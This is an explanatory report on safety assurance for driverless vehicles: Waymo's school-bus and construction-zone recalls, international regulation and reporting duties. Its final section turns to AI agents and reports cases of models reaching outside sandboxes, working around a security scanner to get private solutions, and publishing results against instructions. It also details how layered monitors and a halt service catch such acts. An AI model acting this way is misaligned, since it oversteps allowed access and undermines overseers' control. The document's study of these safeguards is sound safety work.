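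A runtime monitor could have enforced a rule that the car must not pass a bus whose lights are flashing. That would have addressed the fault in the August release, because those cars had already responded to the bus. In January the car was uncertain about the lights, so the rule would have helped only if the monitor made the car wait when it was uncertain and the remote assistant could not overrule the monitor. Such a monitor would sometimes hold the car behind a parked bus unnecessarily, so the car would still need some way to get moving, perhaps a second assistant's confirmation.

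The available counts make it hard to judge how much the update helped. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 19 violations by late November and 23 by late January, which suggests an improvement. But *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate, and said that most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy. Either many more violations followed in early 2026 or NHTSA counts them differently. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them occurred that spring, the August release cannot have caused them.

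Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it.

### Waymo and freeway construction zones, 2026

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more events followed on 19 April. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the company's safety committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them.

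On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day. Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall, updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June, and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones and makes cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one.

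The recall report gives two causes, which may have acted together. The software could fail to recognise the zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a familiar weakness of ODD limits, since a car can stay within a limit only if it detects the relevant condition, in this case a closure. Planned closures can be mapped in advance, but cones that a crew put out or moved an hour ago may not be on any map, and the car has to interpret them correctly at freeway speed.

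The problem returned in the autumn, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 cars that entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onwards. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US 101. The next day, another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Infobae reports that Waymo then changed its operations so that its cars would encounter fewer closures, but that three cars drove through coned-off sections three days later, on 9 November.

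California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo suspended freeway service in its other markets the following week. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes on 19 November and was still developing a remedy. Waymo said that these closed-lane events involved no injuries or collisions.

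An on-board monitor for this hazard would be harder to build than one for school buses, because it would have to solve the same perception problem as the driving software. A second source of information would help more. For example, road agencies could send closure data to the cars, or work crews could carry radio beacons. An SPI would also have helped if Waymo had counted entries per 1,000 closures its cars passed and set a threshold before it resumed service in June, because it would have had a stated limit at which to stop again.

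### Recalls as a corrective tool

In an ordinary recall, owners take their cars to a workshop. Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself, so it can finish the repair before it declares the recall, as it did in the school bus recall. The recall still creates a public record of the defect, the affected versions, the timeline and the remedy. NHTSA can later use that record to ask whether the remedy was adequate.

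Neither of Waymo's two recall reports includes test results. The school-bus report mentions "successful validation" of the fix but not how many bus encounters Waymo tested or how many failures it would have accepted. Everyone could have judged the January violations against a stated criterion, such as no more than one violation in 10,000 encounters. NHTSA opened its recall query almost a year after the last car received the update.

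The reports also define defects by their cause, but the claims in a safety case are about outcomes. Waymo could correctly report that its cars no longer moved off to avoid obstructing a school bus, even while a car passed one on a remote assistant's advice. An indicator tied to the claim "the car stays stopped for a school bus" would count both kinds of failure.

A company can restrict operations while it works on a permanent remedy. According to NHTSA's letter about a separate recall over flooded roads, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 as an interim remedy. CBS News reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The partial freeway restrictions of April and early November did not prevent new entries either. Such partial restrictions work only if the company or the car knows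 where the water or the cones are, and that knowledge was part of what had been missing. A ban on all freeway driving takes away more service but does not require that knowledge.

### The four cases compared

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo, school buses | Waymo, construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that failed | The driver is watching the road | Pulling over is safer than staying put | A car never judges itself to be in the way of a bus it must wait for | The car or its map identifies a closure |
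| Monitor that could have helped | Volvo's emergency brake; checks on the driver | A latch after contact near a person | A rule against passing flashing lights | Closure data from another source |
| Who noticed first | Nobody until the crash | Cruise, within hours | Waymo's field monitoring and the media, from events on the same day | Waymo's committee reviewed it 9 days after the first event |
| Interim restriction | All tests stopped at once | Permits suspended after 22 days | None | Freeway limits one day after the May events; state ban in November |
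| Fix | Several changes, before tests resumed after 9 months | Software recall after 36 days | Update complete after 56 days | Update complete 42 days after the May events; second remedy in development in November |
| What followed | No similar crash reported | No return to driverless service | More violations | More entries |

On-board checks failed in all four cases, which is unsurprising because failures that such checks stop rarely become public. Human supervision did little better. Uber's driver was not watching, Cruise's staff could not intervene in time, and Waymo's assistant gave the wrong answer. Organisational learning worked best at Waymo, where engineers traced the bus problem to one software release in about five weeks. Cruise established the facts overnight but withheld them from the people who could have restricted its cars.

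Better sensors alone would probably not have prevented most of these failures. Uber's car had more than five seconds' warning, a camera on Cruise's car showed the woman's legs, and Waymo's cars had begun to respond to the buses. Only in the construction-zone cases did the cars clearly fail to recognise the hazard, and Waymo cites misplaced priorities as another cause of those cases.

All four cases involve misplaced priorities. Uber's braking delay was meant to reduce needless stops, and Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was meant to clear the lane. Waymo's cars were meant to keep out of the way of buses and, on freeways, to avoid other hazards. Each behaviour had a sensible purpose, but each could delay or override a stop that someone's safety depended on. Engineers could therefore list every behaviour that can do this and treat the conditions for its use as design assumptions. In the village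 shuttle, one such behaviour is the recovery function that drives it clear of the railway tracks. Its engineers need to decide what that function should do if the shuttle has just hit someone at the crossing.

The companies differed more in their responses than in their technical mistakes. Uber stopped all its autonomous driving and changed several protections at once. Waymo kept its cars on the road with the school bus fault for eight weeks, though it could have avoided school hours by giving up some fares. It acted much faster on freeways in May, perhaps because of the danger to road crews or the attention the school bus fault had drawn.

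### What a handful of publicised cases cannot show

These four cases do not establish a failure rate. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, they had about 60,000 in the first 20 weeks of the school year. The 32 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta by January would then be about one in every 1,900 encounters. The true rate could be much higher, because the 32 come from two school districts while the encounters cover the whole country. Waymo also says human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year, but without knowing how many stopped buses those drivers met, nobody can tell which group has the lower violation rate.

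The bus violations are also unusually visible because Austin's school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle that passes them. The school district could therefore keep its own count and challenge the company's. A pedestrian who jumps back from a robotaxi at a dark junction has no such footage. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent failures that an outsider can film. They probably also overrepresent Waymo's failures, because Waymo has far more driverless cars on American roads than its competitors.

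None of the known bus or closed-lane events caused an injury, so they do not contradict the evidence that Waymo's fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But they show a hazard that the injury rate does not yet reflect, since a car that hits a road crew at speed could kill several people.

The largest gap in the public record is in problems that companies caught before anyone was at risk, very few of which appear in it. Waymo's monitoring found the first bus event without a citation or a complaint, and it has presumably found other faults that engineers corrected before the company had to declare them as defects. An operator could publish how many hazardous behaviours it found each year, how long each took to correct, and whether the first report came from its own monitoring, an outsider or a collision. If its own monitoring found 97 of every 100 hazardous behaviours, four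 well-known failures would be weak evidence of how it manages safety, but if it found only 50, they would be a serious warning.

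## What do governments require after approval?

Governments increasingly require companies to monitor automated vehicles in service and report certain failures, although companies can choose whether to publish counts of their vehicles' hazardous behaviour. The broadest agreement so far came on 24 June 2026, when the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations (UN) body in which several dozen governments negotiate vehicle rules, approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. According to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on a company's safety management system, its safety case and its reports from service than on tests with a pass mark. A manufacturer therefore cannot establish safety through one-time track tests alone.

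### Two UN rules with different legal force

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and draft UN Regulation No. 185 have similar content but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement in which countries that apply a regulation accept one another's type approvals under it. GTR 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

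As of November 2026, neither set of rules binds any manufacturer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted after six months, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. It would enter into force that day, except in countries that had objected or given notice that they would not apply it from then. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly a month after the June vote, which does not fit the treaty's timetable for Regulation 185.

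GTR 26 takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for incorporating some or all of the text, and a country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. Countries may also keep stricter rules of their own. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. The rules could still influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence of safety.

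### The management system and the safety case

Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to run a safety management system that covers development, production and the years after deployment. Sidley reports that independent internal and external auditors must examine it periodically. An auditor of the shuttle's manufacturer might pick one late detection from the records and ask who reviewed the video, how soon, and what the company changed as a result. Such an audit can show that a company handles reports as it promised, but not how often the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian.

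The safety case must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the particular driving system is free from unreasonable risk within its ODD. The manufacturer must also show that any simulations it relies on are credible, and authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. The January 2026 draft also calls for an independent review, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade association for car makers and their suppliers, points out that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

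The requirements for how the system drives contain few numbers. The January draft requires it to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, comply with traffic rules and not cause collisions. After a collision, the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This rule would have prohibited the pull-over manoeuvre in which the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that help may take a long time to arrive in some places. The objection has some merit, since a shuttle with a scraped mirror could block a lane for an hour, but a vehicle that has just hit something is poorly equipped to determine whether moving is safe. It would help to define who may authorise the vehicle to move and whether that person can do so remotely.

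Under mutual recognition, the country where a vehicle operates may lack the expertise to interpret its failures, and the safety case cannot fix this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that at a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive an approval from abroad also need the competencies that the draft requires of approval authorities. Britain's representative replied that only the authority granting the approval needs them. Suppose a German authority approves the shuttle and an Italian town buys ten. The Italian authority might have nobody qualified to judge whether a run of late detections on its own streets contradicts the safety case. Not repeating the whole assessment in every country is sensible, but the people who see the failures and the people who understand the safety argument then need a reliable way to reach each other.

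### Recorders and reports

Each vehicle must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-related information about the system's performance. According to Sidley, the data must be protected against tampering and retrievable in a standard format through an electronic interface, and manufacturers must supply the information needed to interpret them. A recorder is most useful for reconstructing an event that somebody already knows about. When the shuttle brakes late and nobody complains, the recording helps only if the operator looks for such events.

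Manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the findings to revise their hazard analysis. They must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The January draft provides for periodic reports and reports on individual occurrences. Its thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a vehicle to be towed.

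The rules also use delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. This is a reasonable measure of how violent a crash was for the people inside, but a poor one for anybody outside. Suppose the village shuttle weighs 3,000 kg and hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 14 m/s (50 km/h). If the two briefly move together, the shuttle's speed changes by

14 × 70/3,070 ≈ 0.3 m/s,

or about 1 km/h. If the same shuttle rolls into a parked 1,500 kg car at 4 m/s, its speed changes by

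4 × 1,500/4,500 ≈ 1.3 m/s,

or about 5 km/h. A threshold set between these values would capture the dented bumper and miss the pedestrian. The injury criterion covers the pedestrian, but only if the company learns of the injury, so a report of any contact with a person would be safer.

A reported occurrence does not automatically lead to a correction. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a proposed addition to the official guidance under which manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but would not necessarily identify anything to correct. Making no correction is sensible when another driver has run a red light, but it is riskier when the same harmless-looking event keeps happening, because a manufacturer may be justified in doing nothing about each report on its own. A safety performance indicator (SPI) with a preset threshold would force the manufacturer to review the whole series.

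The strongest sanction under Regulation 185 is withdrawal of the approval, which affects every vehicle of the type. An authority will hesitate to do this over a handful of near misses, so it matters a lot what it can demand first.

Guidance may settle some of these details. A draft summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes reporting templates and defines the thresholds for critical occurrences, but it cannot create new obligations. The World Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), some weeks after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

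### Proposals for a second phase

Negotiators met in Sydney in October 2026 to plan amendments, before either text had been applied to any vehicle. The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It also wants clearer criteria for classifying occurrences, leading safety indicators, and confidentiality rules for shared data. Its request for explicit links from findings to corrective action and review of the approval suggests that it considers the present links too weak.

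A type approval concerns the vehicle, but the problem in the San Francisco power outage was a backlog of requests to the control room. Each waiting Waymo car was behaving as designed. A useful plan would therefore have to cover the control room as well as the car. It could state what rise in requests triggers the plan, who may halt the service, and where vehicles go when nobody answers their requests.

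Such a plan also needs a realistic estimate of how long it takes to retrieve vehicles. If 1,000 shuttles stall and ten crews can each retrieve two an hour, clearing the streets takes 50 hours. The operator would have to demonstrate in an exercise that most vehicles can leave the road without a crew.

Responsibility for the plan is harder to assign because the manufacturer holds the approval, but the town might operate the shuttles and a contractor might employ the remote assistants. The Commission proposes to separate the duties of designers and operators, and Britain has suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive. The two proposals together would address the overloaded control room more directly than either would alone.

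Britain also submitted many drafting faults. The definition of "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, two reporting templates divide the vehicle into different damage areas, and some units are undefined. Nobody records it when a company remotely disables the automated driving. Britain separately asked about the mitigated risk condition, the UN term for a minimal risk condition, including what the vehicle must record and report after reaching one. These faults matter because regulators cannot compare manufacturers if two of them can correctly classify the same crash in different ways.

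The Commission's work on leading indicators is at an early stage. Using US records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the Commission tested how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision had 0.832, where 1 is perfect. Because crashes are rare, most alarms based on these measures could still be false. The records also come from human drivers. In addition, measuring following distance would not detect a vehicle that passes a stopped school bus. Such measures are better suited to tracking a fleet's trend than to judging single events.

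The mandate summarised by GlobalAutoRegs provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The original text takes about a year to go from the expert group's approval in January 2026 to adoption. At the same pace, a recovery plan agreed in January 2028 would become a requirement in early 2029.

### Great Britain and the European Union

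Great Britain has gone further than the UN rules in assigning duties to named parties. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. The government must itself monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime for the company and, in some circumstances, for its managers.

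The Act requires a Statement of Safety Principles, which is still in draft and must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Until it settles the principles, nobody can tell how far safety in operation would have to fall short to justify a suspension.

The EU already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426. Its recitals provide for a safety management system and for reports of in-use data to type-approval authorities. The original rules required manufacturers to notify authorities of a critical occurrence without delay, to report within a month any other listed occurrence that they had to remedy, and to submit a report every year. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)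 2026/481*.

Even after a vehicle is approved, member states may regulate driverless traffic and the safety of local transport services. A city or national transport authority could therefore close the shuttle's route while the approval of its design remained valid, if national law gave it that power. This is a useful option between doing nothing and withdrawing approval from every vehicle of the type.

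The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale, though the EU has postponed the main duties for such systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act leaves vehicles mostly to type-approval law. Its requirements affect vehicles indirectly, when the Commission takes those requirements into account in new vehicle rules. The shuttle's manufacturer will therefore find its reporting duties in Regulation 2022/1426.

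### The United States and California

Two federal duties matter most in the United States. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Under the version in force from June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, within five days, and lesser ones monthly. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must also notify NHTSA within five working days and recall the vehicles.

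A company can meet both duties and still report a problem late or not at all. Waymo's illegal passes of school buses were not crashes, so the crash order did not cover them. The recall deadline starts when the company itself determines that there is a safety defect, so Waymo may have met it even though it decided on a recall only after fixing its cars.

NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but it does not issue operating permits, so it has none to suspend. It also does not yet have a standard for how competently an automated vehicle must drive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes the agency as admitting that the data and methods for such standards do not yet exist. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover topics such as behavioural competencies, remote assistance and continuous safety monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The agency will accept comments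 until at least 31 July 2027.

States fill part of the gap. California's DMV can suspend driverless permits, as it did with Cruise. The state's 2026 rules also let it impose narrower limits, for example on where a fleet may drive. Companies must report stalled vehicles and hard braking as well as crashes. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to do so.

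The rules also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Ordinary response times are a poor guide to whether a company can meet that limit during a surge like the one in December 2025, so this should be tested in an exercise.

Congress may change this division of powers. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Under uniform rules, companies would not have to satisfy dozens of regulators. But if the law removed state permits without giving NHTSA a comparable power, the country would lose its quickest way to stop a fleet.

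### China

China has turned much of the UN approach into a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN expert group in January that the national rules follow the draft GTR but add further and more detailed provisions. For example, if the user of a level 3 system fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes on the way to a minimal risk condition. Manufacturers can test this ability directly, but they can only argue that a system drives like a careful human.

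| Rules | Status in November 2026 | Who monitors? | What must the company report? | Who can suspend operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting adoption, due about 30 January 2027 | The manufacturer, under audit | Critical and significant occurrences; periodic reports | The authority that granted approval can withdraw it; national law governs use on the road |
| GTR 26 | Needs national adoption | As above, once adopted | As above, once adopted | Whoever national law names |
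| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | The manufacturer | In-use data, including safety occurrences | Approval authorities; member states for local services |
| Great Britain | Act passed; full system planned for late 2027 | The authorised entity, the operator and the government | Safety information set by the authorisation or licence | The government |
| United States, federal | In force | The company | Crashes above set thresholds; safety defects | NHTSA can order a recall but has no permit to suspend |
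| California | In force | The company, with notices from police | Crashes, stalled vehicles, hard braking | The DMV; the CPUC for passenger services |
| China | Applies to new types from July 2027 | The manufacturer | Follows national rules based on the draft GTR | The industry ministry for models on sale; local authorities for services |

The regimes in the table differ most in the last column. All of them rely on the company to find most of the problems, but only some give a public authority a quick and limited way to act on them. California could take Waymo's cars off freeways in November 2026 and leave them on city streets. An authority that could only withdraw a whole approval would have faced a much harder choice between withdrawing it and leaving the cars on freeways.

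### Are the duties worth the burden?

Industry broadly supports the UN rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation urged the United States to vote for GTR 26, though it raised objections in the same letter. One was that manufacturers would have to report the same crash twice. American manufacturers already send data to NHTSA under the crash order and an older early-warning system, and the association sees no benefit in describing the crash again on a different form. It is right to object to a second form, because a single report that satisfied both the UN and American rules would cost less and produce fewer contradictions.

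The association also considers the injury threshold too low. "Medical attention" might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and a car that detects ambulances to identify injuries could raise false alarms. A tow does not always indicate a serious crash either, because a minor knock that disables a sensor may leave a car undrivable.

These examples show that the definitions need work, but the number of reports should be manageable. At Waymo's rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have fewer than three injury crashes in that time. Investigating each one takes far longer than reporting it, but a company with thousands of cars on public roads ought to investigate injuries anyway.

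Fixed costs are a stronger objection. A company has to build the management system, write the safety case and pay for audits before it carries its first passenger, and these costs are much the same for ten shuttles as for a thousand. The association warns that they could fall hardest on small manufacturers and new entrants. It suggests accepting existing certificates, such as those for ISO 26262, where they cover the same subject matter. Companies would then avoid repeating work on functional safety, but they would still need evidence about unrecognised pedestrians.

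The association also argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules call for, and concludes that American regulators should concentrate on oversight after deployment. But that oversight needs much of the same expertise, because somebody has to judge whether a pattern of reports contradicts the safety case. A shortage of assessors is a better reason to train more of them and start with small fleets than to leave safety cases unread until after an accident.

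### Confidentiality and candour

A safety case reveals design choices, test methods and known weaknesses, so manufacturers worry about leaks to competitors. In the United States they also worry about lawsuits, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants internal safety analyses protected from being used as admissions in court.

The concern that safety cases will be used against companies in court deserves more sympathy than the one about trade secrets. An engineer who writes "the detector may miss people in wheelchairs at dusk" has done what a good safety case requires, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use that sentence against the company. If companies respond by recording fewer doubts, everyone is worse off. Yet full protection would let a company that ignored a known hazard use its safety case to avoid accountability. A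 reasonable compromise would protect the analysis but not the facts of an event or the record of the company's response.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, asks for independent review of safety cases, public summaries and regular updates based on operational data (AAMVA, 2026). It also proposes an international database of incidents, with public figures on near misses, traffic violations and software updates.

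AAMVA and the manufacturers' association disagree mainly about how much of a submission should remain public after redaction. AAMVA accepts that confidential business information needs protection, and the association accepts the publication of redacted versions. Event counts would be the easiest data to publish first, since the number of times a shuttle blocked a road reveals almost nothing about how its software works. Disengagement rates, which AAMVA also wants published, are a poor measure of safety and would be better left out.

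### Checking what companies report

All these regimes depend heavily on data that companies collect about themselves. Audits of procedures might not have revealed that Cruise's first written reports omitted the dragging. Penalties for false reports help only if somebody can discover that a report is false. Honest companies also miss events, such as hazards that their vehicles never recognised.

Defenders of self-reporting reply that nobody else has the data. A regulator cannot watch every street, and only the manufacturer knows what its software detected. This is a good reason to make the company the main source, but regulators need not rely on it alone, because other sources already exist, including police notices, emergency dispatch records and school bus cameras.

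Regulators can use such sources to estimate how much a company misses. Suppose the shuttle's operator reports 60 blocked roads in a year. Police and bus drivers independently record 20, of which 12 also appear among the operator's 60. The operator therefore caught 60% of the events that outsiders saw. If it did equally well with the rest, the true total is about

60/0.6 = 100.

With so few events the estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 75 to 165. It is also more likely to be too low than too high, because events serious enough for the police to notice are more likely to reach the operator's records. Still, the regulator could learn from it that the operator's count of 60 is probably incomplete, which no audit of the 60 reports could reveal. The method works only if both lists record the time, place and type of each event consistently enough to match, so the conflicting templates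 in the UN rules are worth correcting before the first reports arrive.

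## Can these methods assure software agents built on general-purpose AI?

The reporting rules for vehicles can name the events that matter, such as a collision or a blocked road, because a vehicle does one job. A software agent is a program that works towards a goal by choosing actions one after another and observing their results, and it may do many different jobs. In the newest agents, a general-purpose AI model chooses the actions, and other programs, called tools, carry them out by searching files, running code or sending messages. Researchers also call such a model a foundation model, because developers train it on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks.

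Suppose the shuttle's operator gives an agent access to its maintenance records, its email and the workshop's booking system, and asks it to arrange every overdue brake inspection. The agent can't steer a shuttle, but if it marks an inspection as done that nobody has done, an assumption behind the stopping distance may become false. The engineers assured the shuttle itself using a bounded operating domain, assumptions they could measure, an independent monitor and a safe fallback, but each of these is only partly available for an agent.

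### The operating domain

The operator can define the agent's permissions more exactly than an operating condition such as "light rain". The agent may read every maintenance record but change only bookings, send messages only to the workshop and spend at most €500 a day. Ordinary software can enforce these limits without interpreting what the agent is doing.

Permissions limit the agent's actions but not the situations it encounters. An email from the workshop can contain any text, including a mistaken instruction, and the effect of a permitted action depends on what came before it. An agent that chooses among 20 kinds of action at each of 50 steps has 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences. Most are harmless or pointless, but nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

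The limits also have to hold. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else. In several incidents in 2026, agents in training or under test reached outside systems that their developers had meant to isolate them from. The isolation of a test environment is therefore a design assumption, like the shuttle's braking rate, and needs its own evidence.

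That assumption can become false even if nobody alters the sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, while a newer model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying. The sandbox had worked with earlier models partly because they gave up.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company no longer relies on sandboxes alone. OpenAI considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. Such testing is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the next model may be better at finding them than the models that did the testing.

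### What can an operator measure?

In one respect agents leave better records than vehicles, because every command an agent issues passes through software that can record it. The shuttle has no log entry for a pedestrian it failed to detect. An agent's operator could count cancelled bookings, money spent and attempts to open forbidden files, and set a threshold for each as a safety performance indicator.

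The most important assumption is that the agent does only what its user has authorised, and no instrument measures authorisation. Cancelling an inspection is right if the town has sold the shuttle and wrong if the agent is just shortening its list, but the command is the same in both cases. Engineers can measure some causes of unauthorised actions. For example, OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks. It reports that training a model to remember them kept it behaving as intended for longer, but gives no figures.

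### Monitors that follow a whole task

A monitor that checks actions one at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. OpenAI saw this during limited internal use of its long-running model. In one task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and when a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner. OpenAI paused the internal deployment because of such incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

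Pausing the session makes a monitor much more effective against an agent that keeps trying. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of forbidden attempts, independently each time. If it only blocks the attempts it detects, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the first detection pauses the session, the chance falls to 1%, because the agent has to get through on its first attempt. The benefit disappears if users resume paused sessions without reviewing them, which they are more likely to do after many false alarms. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

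Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but it timed out. The low rating may be fair if the machine was doing nothing important, but the timeout doesn't justify it, because safety engineers grade a near miss by what could have happened. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access, but without the number of sessions, outsiders cannot calculate what failure rate this rules out.

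NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI had expanded the monitoring into layers by October. Small classifiers first screen the model's internal activity. A second AI model then reviews recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. The reviewing model also receives a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers do not flag. This sample will probably miss any particular event that the classifiers overlook, but it helps to estimate how many there are. If they overlook 40, the sample should contain about two. Activity from OpenAI's most advanced training runs and from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, goes straight to the reviewing model.

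Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports how quickly OpenAI's monitoring system detected two incidents. When OpenAI replayed the records of a July incident, the system raised an alert after about 30 minutes, more than 30 hours before the most serious consequence. OpenAI already knew about that incident when it expanded the monitoring, so a live incident in September is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

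### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Stopping a software agent is easier than stopping a shuttle. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a service that can halt a job on its research systems within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. OpenAI put the check in this software because it is more uniform than the code of individual jobs, which researchers often change. Simplex relies on a simple backup for a similar reason.

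The decision to stop can take much longer than 35 seconds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described OpenAI's rules in August. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour and another seven before Control Room stopped it. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so checking more often would take more computing.

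Stopping at the kerb usually puts the shuttle in a minimal risk condition, but stopping a software agent leaves everything as it was at that moment. If the agent has cancelled ten inspections and rebooked four, six shuttles have no inspection. Some actions also cannot be undone. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on a public site, although its instructions were to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. Nobody was harmed, but an operator would be equally unable to take back passengers' medical details if an agent published them.

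The drone standard F3269 suggests a partial remedy, because it forbids the complex function from operating where no recovery function would work. The operator of a software agent could apply the same rule by sorting the agent's actions by whether someone can reverse them. If the system kept old bookings for a week, the agent could change bookings freely. The system could also hold outgoing emails long enough for a monitor to read them and respond. Deleting the last copy of a record has no recovery function, so a person would have to approve it first. This arrangement depends on engineers sorting the actions correctly and on the person continuing to read each request, even after approving 200 of them.

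### Safety cases for training runs

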